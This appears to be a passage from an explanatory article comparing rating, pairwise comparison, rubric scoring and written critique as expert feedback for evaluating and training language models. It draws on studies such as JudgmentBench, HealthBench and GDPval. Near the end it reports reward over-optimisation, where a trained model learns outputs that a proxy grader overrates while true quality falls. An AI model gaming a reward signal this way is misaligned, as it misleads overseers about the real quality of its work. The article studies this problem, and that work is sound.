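Bansal and colleagues ran the foundational study of how scoring and comparing differ as feedback for language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger model, provided most of the feedback, with 24,600 scores and 46,500 comparisons. Thirteen crowd workers also scored 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item. The researchers turned the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4, and checked them against the direct comparisons.

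The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the human pairs, but most of these disagreements involved ties rather than reversed preferences.

| Result for the 500 human pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other picked a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

A seven-point scale easily produces ties, because two responses can differ and still both get a 5. When both formats picked a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still poor, as the formats matched on 40.6% of pairs, while unrelated judgements would have matched on about 33%, given how often each format produced each result.

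Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with format. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, and their judgments were noisy. One worker's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The study lacks a second round of scores from new people, which would show how often scores disagree with other scores. The GPT-3.5-Turbo results avoid part of this problem because the same model did both jobs. Its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs but gave opposite winners on only 8.9%. Many of its ties arose because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever the model changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses.

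Bansal and colleagues suggest that people use different criteria when scoring one answer than when comparing two. Their abstract says raters gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. In an example in the body of the paper, however, the people comparing liked the denser answer and found the other one dull, while the people scoring marked that same dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. Raters may well change their criteria with the format, but the study doesn't establish which criterion goes with which format. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were also closer in quality, so small differences and random noise probably explain much of the disagreement.

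The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each instruction. Human raters judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by comparison, an ordinary Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the answer picked by the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and the answer picked by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, the score-trained model improved on the ordinary answer by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by about 4, a difference well within chance for 553 instructions. So a developer who tested with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make better training data, while one who tested with scores would see no real difference.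 Testing in both formats is an easy way to find out whether an improvement depends on how people were asked.

Wang and colleagues later compared the formats more fairly. Annotators scored two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose between them on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. This time the formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the gap in helpfulness scores. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparing picked up differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record.

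This doesn't refute the earlier study, because Wang's annotators gave both kinds of answer in one sitting with both responses in front of them. Anyone who has just given a 4 and a 2 will tend to prefer the 4. The researchers also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removes a lot of noise. Bansal and colleagues had asked people to score two responses side by side, and those scores disagreed with the separately collected ones on 58% of pairs. Seeing the alternative may change the score, or these workers' scores may have been hard to reproduce.

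Format mattered less for training than Bansal's results suggest. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained on scores reached 93.0%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%, and one that also used the strength of each preference reached 92.7%. Training on scores first and strength-weighted comparisons second gave 93.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the important thing is to use everything the annotators recorded. The gaps are small and come from one benchmark of general chat, safety, mathematics and code, so they are weak evidence of what a lawyer's judgements would add.

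### What a bare comparison leaves out

Some developers collect more than they use. The team behind Meta's Llama 3 asked annotators whether the preferred response was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. In training, it merged the top two grades and discarded everything else. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe this as a waste of both samples and information, and propose a loss that keeps the grades:

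loss = −Z ln σ(d) − (1 − Z) ln σ(−d)

Here d is the first response's reward minus the second's, and Z is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the annotator's answer. If the first response clearly wins, Z = 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as d grows. For a tie, Z = 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. For "slightly better", Liu and colleagues suggest Z = 0.75, which makes the loss lowest at d = ln 3, or about 1.10, the same difference the 40 lawyers produced by splitting 30 to 10.

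Liu and colleagues want annotators to read "slightly better" as "75% of people would prefer this one". Their theory assumes only that annotators' answers average out to the true share of people who prefer each response. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was within a pound of it. Under this assumption, they prove that graded feedback gives a reward model less noise to fit than plain wins and losses do. In their experiments, finer grades made reward models more accurate on both familiar and new kinds of data, and including some tied pairs also helped.

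The number attached to each grade is a convention, though. The lay summary of the 2025 conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as its example value for "slightly better", which would make the ideal reward difference 0.41 instead of 1.10. Averaging also can't correct an error that most raters share.

Even a perfect estimate of how many people prefer a response doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly every lawyer would choose a draft with the right expiry date over one with the wrong date, and a draft without a spelling mistake over the same draft with one. Both win rates are close to 100%, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally large.

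Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first gives the better answer about the warrant, and the second writes the better thank-you note. One developer cares more about the warrant and another about the note, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. Their comparison data will be identical because it doesn't record how much they care about each prompt. Any training method must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong one.

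The trade-off also comes up in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization and tracked its loss on 100 test examples, the loss rose on 27% of them, even though the average improved. Training made some answers worse to improve others, with no information about which ones mattered.

To address this, the researchers measure improvements in money. They argue that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a 5 on an ordinary rating scale isn't five times as good as a 1. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that people who named larger amounts wouldn't dominate, and trained the model to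 make reward differences match the scaled amounts.

In the most direct test, labellers saw two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the money labels led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, the money labels led to the preferred model in 44 and the plain comparisons in 16. These counts overlap because both results can count as right when the labeller was indifferent.

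With real chatbot training, the gains were smaller. Both methods produced the preferred response about equally often on new examples, at 51.6% with money labels and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted examples by how much labellers would pay, the model trained with money labels led by 56.7% to 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, it trailed by 55.6% to 66.7%. That is the right trade-off if accuracy matters more than style, but the differences are modest and nobody paid real money. The amounts also depend on what labellers know, so a lay reader who doesn't know that the sale ends the warrant would pay nothing to correct the date.

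A comparison can also hide that both responses are bad. If both drafts tell the client to wait until 2029, the annotator still has to pick one as better. Wang's annotators could answer "neither response is valid" instead of choosing a winner, and the researchers left those answers out of the preference data. For the warrant email, a developer should count such answers before removing them, since they show how often the system fails completely.

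### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known large test that relies on expert comparisons. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, the researchers collected three attempts at every task and had three people grade each attempt.

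Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time if every comparison had a winner, so experienced professionals with an hour to spend still disagreed quite often about which piece of work was better. They considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and may have weighed these differently. The blinding was also imperfect, because some models' outputs had recognisable features, and Grok's occasionally referred to Grok by name.

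GDPval also shows that a win rate can count a usable report and a dangerous one as the same loss. It had other experts rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% in the catastrophic group, which covered things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest described work that was usable but weaker.

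Comparison suits GDPval's main purpose of tracking models against professionals. The human work is a common reference, and a developer can replace it with stronger work as models improve, so the test can keep measuring progress. But the experts didn't also score each piece of work on its own, as attorneys did with a rubric in JudgmentBench, so GDPval can't show whether comparing produced better judgements than scoring would have.

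### Choosing a format and noticing a bad choice

| Situation | Format to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an email is fit to send | Rating, with each point described in words | A comparison has a winner even if both drafts are wrong |
| Ranking several systems | Comparison with a common reference | Raters don't need to share a standard for each score |
| Telling apart outputs that are all fairly good | Comparison | A short scale gives many of them the same score |
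| Judging long documents that share little source material | Rating | The expert reads one document per judgement |
| Training a model whose mistakes vary in seriousness | Graded comparison, or a money value | A bare win counts a spelling mistake and a lost warrant equally |

For most expert work, a graded comparison with options for "equal" and "neither is acceptable" is a sensible default, since giving the added detail takes very little extra effort. People may choose "equal" to avoid hard choices, which is why Wang and colleagues left it out, but forcing a choice between two equivalent drafts only adds noise.

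Bunched scores are the easiest sign of trouble to spot. In Bansal's study, about 80% of responses scored above the middle of the scale, and human raters gave many of them a perfect 7. The crowd's translation scores were bunched too. The outputs may really be equally good. To check, a developer can have an expert compare a few outputs that share a score, then repeat the comparison on another day. If the expert prefers the same ones both times, the scale was too coarse. If the choices change, there may be no difference worth measuring.

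Comparisons can fail in the opposite direction, when one side wins every time. If A beats B in all 40 comparisons, the odds are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives no finite utility difference. The developer knows A is better but can't say by how much. This happens when the reference is far too weak, and using opponents closer in quality will fix it.

Preferences can also be circular. A rater might pick the stiff draft over the polished one because the stiff draft has the right date, and the polished draft over a third that gives no date because the polished draft at least answers the question. The same rater might then pick the third draft over the stiff one because the third is more pleasant to read. No set of utilities can reproduce all three choices, so a Bradley-Terry model has to treat at least one of them as noise.

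A circle, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is sometimes noise. Random choices would produce one a quarter of the time, so a few circles among very similar drafts mean little. The developer can repeat the three comparisons in a shuffled order. If the circle disappears, the drafts are probably too close to separate without more judgements. If it comes back, the rater is using a different standard for each pair, and the developer should ask about the date and the tone separately.

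## Scoring against a written rubric

If a lawyer gives the polished warrant email a 1, or picks the clumsy draft over it, the developer has to guess why. A rubric records the reason, but its author has to foresee what will matter, and any mistake in the criteria or their point values affects every score based on them.

### From criteria to a total

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the calculation like this:

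score = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + ... + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_k)

Here c_1 is 1 if the response meets the first criterion and 0 if it doesn't, w_1 is the weight of that criterion, and so on up to the last criterion, k. Dividing by the sum of the weights puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. The researchers also want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a rater can judge it without specialist knowledge. "Gives the correct expiry date" isn't self-contained, because the rater would have to interpret the warrant. A better criterion is "Says that the warrant ends when the sale closes, if that comes before 30 June 2029", because a lawyer has already interpreted the warrant for the rater.

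Suppose the lawyer writes five criteria that earn points and one that takes points away. The table shows how the polished draft, the clumsy draft and a third, evasive draft score on them. The evasive draft is as pleasant to read as the polished one, but it gives no date and advises the client to check its agreement.

| Criterion | Points | Polished | Clumsy | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the warrant ends when the sale closes, if that comes before 30 June 2029 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
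| Uses words that a client without legal training would know | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes each point only once | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has a clear layout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is courteous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives 30 June 2029 as the expiry date without mentioning the sale | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **4** | **6** |

Without the negative criterion, the polished draft would outscore the clumsy one 6 to 4, even though the date is worth twice as much as anything else. The deduction corrects their order, but the evasive draft, which doesn't answer the client's question, still ranks first.

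The lawyer could make the date criterion worth 7 points, more than the other four criteria combined. The clumsy draft would then win 7 to 6, but adding a 2-point criterion for a helpful subject line could reverse the result. A more durable fix is to fail any draft that misses the date criterion, whatever its total.

Including negative weights in the denominator can push a score above the intended maximum of 1. If the −5 is included, the weights add up to 5, and a perfect email with 10 points scores 2. Developers can avoid this by dividing only by the points a draft can earn. Gunjal's team avoided it by phrasing criteria about faults positively, such as "avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights.

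A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its point value. One sample rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper assigns −1 to the criterion that an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. If the criterion is read literally, an answer that avoids the mistake meets it and loses a point.

Choosing the weights is harder than adding them up. In one of their methods, Gunjal and colleagues gave 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones, so four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares every pair of criteria and judges which is more important, instead of assigning all the weights at once. A lawyer could do the same with the five positive criteria above in ten quick comparisons. But the method gives every verdict the same fixed ratio, so judging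 the date slightly more important than the layout has the same effect as judging it vastly more important.

Overlapping criteria also give the quality they share more weight than anyone intended. *CSPF* (2026) lists overlap among the common faults of rubrics, along with gaps, redundancy and criteria that reward the wrong thing. In the warrant rubric, four of the five positive criteria reward some kind of polish. The lawyer may have thought of each as minor, but together they are worth 6 of the 10 points.

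### Physicians' criteria as a benchmark

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this method on a large scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) says that it contains 5,000 health conversations organised into seven themes, has five axes of evaluation, and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote positive and negative criteria for individual conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) says that graders mark each criterion as met or not met.

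A language model does the routine marking, so a developer can test a new system without more work from the physicians. To check the automated grader, physicians made 60,896 judgements on 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. GPT-4.1, as the grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, although physicians disagreed among themselves on 22.5% of cases. This check tests whether the grader applies a criterion as a physician would, but not whether the criteria would expose a dangerous answer.

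*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring against a rubric detects clinical errors. The researchers took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single clinical error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, leaving the rest unchanged. An automated grader then scored the original and the altered copy against the same physician-written rubric. The most common result was a tie. The researchers also calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so the result would be 1 if the rubric caught every error and 0.5 if it caught none. It was 0.599 for HealthBench and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional, a related test with about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

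Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which the reviewers agreed were serious, were among the errors that changed scores least. Nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally. Neither limitation explains why adding a clinical error so often left the score unchanged.

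A rubric author can foresee that a model might send home a patient who needs a hospital, and write a criterion for it, but can't list every wrong number that might appear beside the right drug. Criteria written for one question did better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), but only when they named the fact that the error had changed. The warrant rubric has the same gap. It catches the wrong expiry date, 30 June 2029, but an email with the correct date and the wrong price per share would get full marks.

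Farrow's team tried two fixes. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The team then used a program to check each claim in 380 pairs of answers that had tied against search results. The program flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but no expert checked those claims, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

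### The same lawyers, two formats

HealthBench has rubric scores but no comparisons. JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, has both. It was a collaboration between Stanford Law School, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey supplied the tasks, along with rubrics written by legal experts and reviewed by other legal experts. There were 16 transactional and 14 litigation tasks. One task is to analyze when a set of warrants expires, and its rubric has 14 criteria.

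The researchers needed drafts whose quality ranking they knew without relying on either format. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Each prompt set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task and level, so different lawyers usually read different drafts.

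The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. The formats alternated from task to task. Yang and colleagues checked how well each format recovered the intended order.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
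| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The researchers calculated the first figure for rubrics by checking which of two drafts scored higher, counting a tie as half. They calculated the rank correlation from one ordering of the three levels per task. It is 1 when the order is as intended, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 when the order is reversed. Random orders average 0.

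The rubrics did little better than chance. After pooling, they put 51 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order, compared with 82 for comparisons. (Thirty tasks with three pairs each make 90.)

### How weak judgements pool into a strong ranking

It may seem odd that lawyers who were right only two-thirds of the time produced a nearly perfect ranking. The 1,530 comparisons work out at 17 for each of the 90 pairs, so the ranking depends on what most of the 17 said. Suppose each judgement is right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance that a majority of 17 is right is the chance of 9 or more correct judgements:

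P(majority right) = sum over k from 9 to 17 of C(17, k) p^k (1 − p)^(17 − k)

C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 17 are right. With p = 0.669, a single judgement is right 67% of the time, a majority of three about 74% and a majority of 17 about 93%. With p = 0.542, the rubrics' rate, a majority of 17 is right only about 64% of the time. Pooling 17 judgements therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to nearly 30. For a developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair, the relevant figure is 66.9%, not 0.908.

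The judgements are probably not independent, though. Each lawyer compared the same three drafts in pairs, so a lawyer who misread one draft could get two comparisons wrong. Lawyers may also share tastes, and if most of them like the same irrelevant feature, seventeen opinions provide much less information than they appear to.

Pairs of lawyers agreed on which level was better 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently picked the intended winner with probability 0.669. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it can't detect a shared preference that happened to favour the intended winner, and there was an obvious candidate for such a preference.

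### Length, and what the intended order measured

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the draft from the higher level was longer. The excellent drafts were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. A rater who always picked the longer draft would have been much more accurate than the lawyers.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by roughly as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons. Their preference for the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now chose the weaker draft more often than not.

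To separate the effects, the researchers assumed that extra length helps a draft as much as missing length hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, then:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length was therefore associated with about 66% of the original advantage above chance, though the data are compatible with anything from about 43% to 94%. With length balanced, the excellent draft would win 57% of the time.

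Not all of the 66% is bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out. Rewriting a draft to reach a word count may also have changed its quality. But the result makes pooling votes look less attractive. If each lawyer picks the excellent draft 43.7% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it only about 30% of the time, so hiring more lawyers would make the answer worse.

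The 57% and the rubrics' 54.2% don't show that the formats are nearly equal, because the 57% comes from a smaller set of comparisons and the researchers didn't rescore the rubrics with the lengths reversed. Longer drafts probably meet more criteria too.

The intended order is open to question. None of the six qualities is correctness, and nobody planted errors in the drafts, so JudgmentBench doesn't show which format would better catch errors such as a wrong expiry date. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real draft may be thorough but imprecise. When GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of drafts with mixed qualities, comparisons still outperformed rubric scoring, 58% to 45%, but no lawyer repeated that test.

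The results by seniority also raise doubt about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience picked the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, and those with 20 years or more did so in 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be chance. But partners who have read thousands of memos may not think the longer one is better, in which case the intended order is wrong.

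### Where the rubric scores went wrong

Total scores varied widely, so the rubrics' poor result didn't come from every draft getting full marks, but the variation had little to do with the drafts' intended level. When Yang and colleagues compared drafts one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate drafts, the excellent one earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

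Only one rubric was tried for each task, so the problem could be with these rubrics rather than with rubrics in general. They were written before the six qualities were defined. In five of them, 80% of the items matched one of those qualities, but mostly completeness, which leaves fewer items for measuring sharper reasoning or a firmer conclusion. Some of what lawyers respond to may also be hard to state as a criterion.

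Deductions caused a problem for the automated graders. GPT-5.4 gave excellent drafts more positive points on average than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9), so they scored lower overall. When the researchers removed the deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored excellent drafts above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. The instructions told it to count every occurrence of a fault, so longer drafts may have lost more points simply because they contained more to fault. Removing deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

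All eight automated graders recovered the intended order better by comparing texts than by scoring them against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at comparing, with 89.0% against 46.5% for its rubric scores. However, a grader that favoured longer text would do equally well at comparing, so these results support comparison less strongly than they appear to.

The two companies' involvement is another possible source of bias. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, Snorkel AI recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers, and an employee of each company co-wrote the paper. Harvey's rubrics performed poorly, so a bias in its favour is unlikely. The researchers also published the length test, even though it weakens their main result. Still, repeating the study with rubrics from another source would be more useful than analysing the same data further.

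Other legal researchers are moving towards comparing responses for a related reason. Guha (2026) uses pairwise preferences to rank responses in LegalBench2, arguing that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree.

### Diagnosis, auditing and training

Rubric marks can show a developer what to fix, such as that the new version of the email system gets the greeting right every time but the expiry date wrong in one email out of eight. Comparisons can show that the new version beats the old one in 60% of cases, but not which errors it makes. With a rubric, if the client later complains, the firm can also look up which criteria the email met and who chose them. Yang and colleagues themselves think rubrics may remain useful for this kind of analysis.

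Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward in training. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same for science prompts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria, and training favoured the higher-scoring answers. The best version outperformed training with a plain 1-to-10 score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

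A smaller experiment on HealthBench questions separates the ingredients.

| What GPT-4o-mini had when it scored each answer in training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

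The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gain between the first and last rows, and turning it into a rubric adds 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, whatever its format. Weights and negative criteria made little difference here. Rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, complete rubrics scored 37.2%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

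The best results came when GPT-4o-mini read the criteria and then gave the answer one overall score, without adding up points. That fits the problems with the warrant rubric. Perhaps the criteria are useful as reminders, and much of the damage comes from adding up points.

However, HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics as GPT-4o-mini applies them. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem, but the gain there is much smaller. More importantly, the researchers didn't train a model on comparisons. Their baselines were mostly scores on a scale, so the experiment shows that rubrics beat a vague rating but doesn't compare rubrics with preferences.

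JudgmentBench can't fill that gap, because Yang and colleagues didn't train any models, and a format that is better for ranking finished drafts isn't necessarily better for training. In their test, 17 lawyers judged each pair, but training requires rewards for many thousands of new outputs that no lawyer will read. A developer using comparisons trains a reward model on them and hopes that it generalises. With rubrics, an automated grader can apply the criteria directly to each new answer, but someone has to supply criteria for each new prompt. Either approach could fail at this stage, even if the original judgements were good.

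Training could also amplify any consistent bias in the judgements. A model trained on JudgmentBench's comparisons might learn to write longer responses, while one trained on its rubrics might learn to meet the listed criteria and neglect everything else. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which training on rubric rewards made responses more complete but less factually accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which training on checklists produced better instruction following than training with preference-trained reward models. That study compared the two methods directly but did not involve legal or medical judgement.

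To find out which kind of judgement works better for the warrant email, a developer would have lawyers give both kinds on the same drafts, train one model on each, and have other lawyers check new emails for errors that neither method had targeted. A mixture might work best. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones outperformed either alone.

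### Testing a rubric before use

A developer can find most of the faults above in a few days, before paying for thousands of scores. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Score some real drafts and look at each criterion.** Have two lawyers apply the warrant rubric to 20 drafts from several systems. If all 20 are courteous, the courtesy criterion adds a point to everything and separates nothing, so drop it or keep it only as a safeguard. If the lawyers mark a criterion differently, ask each what they took it to mean, and rewrite it.

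2. **Plant errors that the author hasn't seen.** Someone other than the rubric's author should take 30 sound emails and put one serious mistake into a copy of each. Ten could have the wrong expiry date, and the rest could have mistakes of other kinds, such as a wrong share price or the name of the wrong company. Suppose the score falls for all ten wrong dates but for only four of the other twenty. The rubric then works as a test of the date and should not be the only check on accuracy. The developer can add criteria for the missed errors, but should test them on a fresh set, because any rubric will catch mistakes that its author has just read.

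3. **Make changes that shouldn't matter.** Lengthen some emails without adding information, and rewrite the greetings in others. If padding raises the score, look for criteria that reward mere mention of a topic. If it lowers the score, check whether deductions pile up with each repetition, and consider capping them.

4. **Compare the totals with experts' choices.** Take eight drafts, making sure that the better ones aren't always longer, and have several lawyers who haven't seen the rubric compare them in pairs. Eight drafts make 28 pairs. *GenRubric* (2026) uses a strict measure for checking one rubric against another, which also works here. A pair counts as correct only if the rubric gives the same result as the experts, whether that is a win for one draft or a tie. If the rubric matches the lawyers on 15 of the 28 pairs and a second group of lawyers matches them on 23, the rubric is losing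 something that lawyers can see. If the second group manages only 16, the lawyers don't agree on an order for the rubric to recover.

5. **Change the weights.** Recalculate the totals with equal weights, then with the most important criterion doubled. If the winner changes, the ranking depends on numbers that someone probably chose in a few minutes. Turn the criteria that must never fail into pass-or-fail conditions, and use the total only for drafts that pass.

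6. **Check the grader separately.** If a language model will apply the rubric, compare its marks with a lawyer's, one criterion at a time, because a matching total can hide errors that cancel out. Then keep the same grader for every system. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that a stricter grader marked fewer criteria as met for every model it tested, and that some models changed places in the ranking.

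A rubric that passes the second test and fails the fourth is still useful for finding errors, but not for ranking. The developer could then combine the formats. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a prompt in which an automated grader marks each criterion as passed or failed for both drafts and says which draft is better on that criterion. A lawyer could do the same with the warrant email, then choose an overall winner. The lawyer would record the wrong date but wouldn't have to choose the winner by adding up the marks.

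## Collecting written critiques, marked errors and direct edits

Grading with the warrant rubric couldn't reveal a wrong share price because no criterion covered it. A lawyer who writes a critique, marks errors or edits the draft can report any fault they notice, including those the developer didn't expect. This feedback is harder to use than scores or wins, which a developer can average or count. The developer must first turn comments, highlights and rewrites into something a model can learn from.

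### Writing a critique

A lawyer might write this about the polished draft: "It gives 30 June 2029 as the expiry date, but the warrant expires when the sale closes, if that is sooner. The buyer expects to close in March 2027. Correct the date and tell the client to act before closing." A reader can tell from this where the error is, why it is an error and how to fix it. "Overlooks the sale" is quicker to write, but the reader has to work out the fix.

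Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques for *HelpSteer3* from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Each critique had to be 2 to 10 sentences long and open with a fixed phrase, ranging from "The response is not helpful" to "The response is perfectly helpful". The fixed opening is worth copying because it takes little effort and puts a five-point rating inside every critique. Annotators for science and programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience.

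Three to five people critiqued each response, and the researchers kept the critiques from the three whose opening ratings agreed most. In an early batch, the outliers had tended to be mistaken. The researchers give the example of one person who finds a response slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful. If one lawyer and four lay readers rated the polished warrant email, their ratings could split the same way and the filter would drop the lawyer's critique, so a developer should apply it only among people with the same knowledge.

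A developer can give the critique to a model that revises the draft, or use it to teach an automated grader what experts look for. Wang's team tried revision by training one model to write critiques like the annotators' and another to revise responses using them, then attaching both to an existing chatbot. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an automated grader, the chatbot scored 85.0 alone, 84.5 with a reviser that received no critiques, and 86.4 with one that did. Each score has a margin of about 1.5 points either way, so the differences could be due to chance. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, the chatbot scored 57.6 alone and did better with the reviser that received no critiques (67.4) than with the one that did (64.4).

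Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques help with hard tasks but not with simple ones. The evidence for this is limited, but the conclusion seems plausible because a reviser working on a hard task without guidance has more chances to change the wrong thing.

### Teaching a grader from critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used critiques to improve a proxy, a grader that, like a reward model, scores the outputs that the expert has no time to read. At first, outputs that score higher with the proxy are also better in the expert's view. Then the model starts to produce outputs that the proxy overrates, so the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. With an untrained proxy, this over-optimisation began within a few hundred training steps.

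Their remedy is a loop:

1. Train the model against the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when the expert's scores on a small sample begin to fall.
3. Collect fresh critiques of what the model now writes.
4. Update the proxy with those critiques, then resume training.

The experiments used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. In one task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment in an AI alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued those. Each critique ended with a score out of 100. The proxy was based on the same model that was being trained.

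To find the best achievable result, the researchers trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measure other methods by the performance gap recovered, the share of that gain each method achieved. Recovering 35% on stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points.

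| How the proxy learned to grade | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
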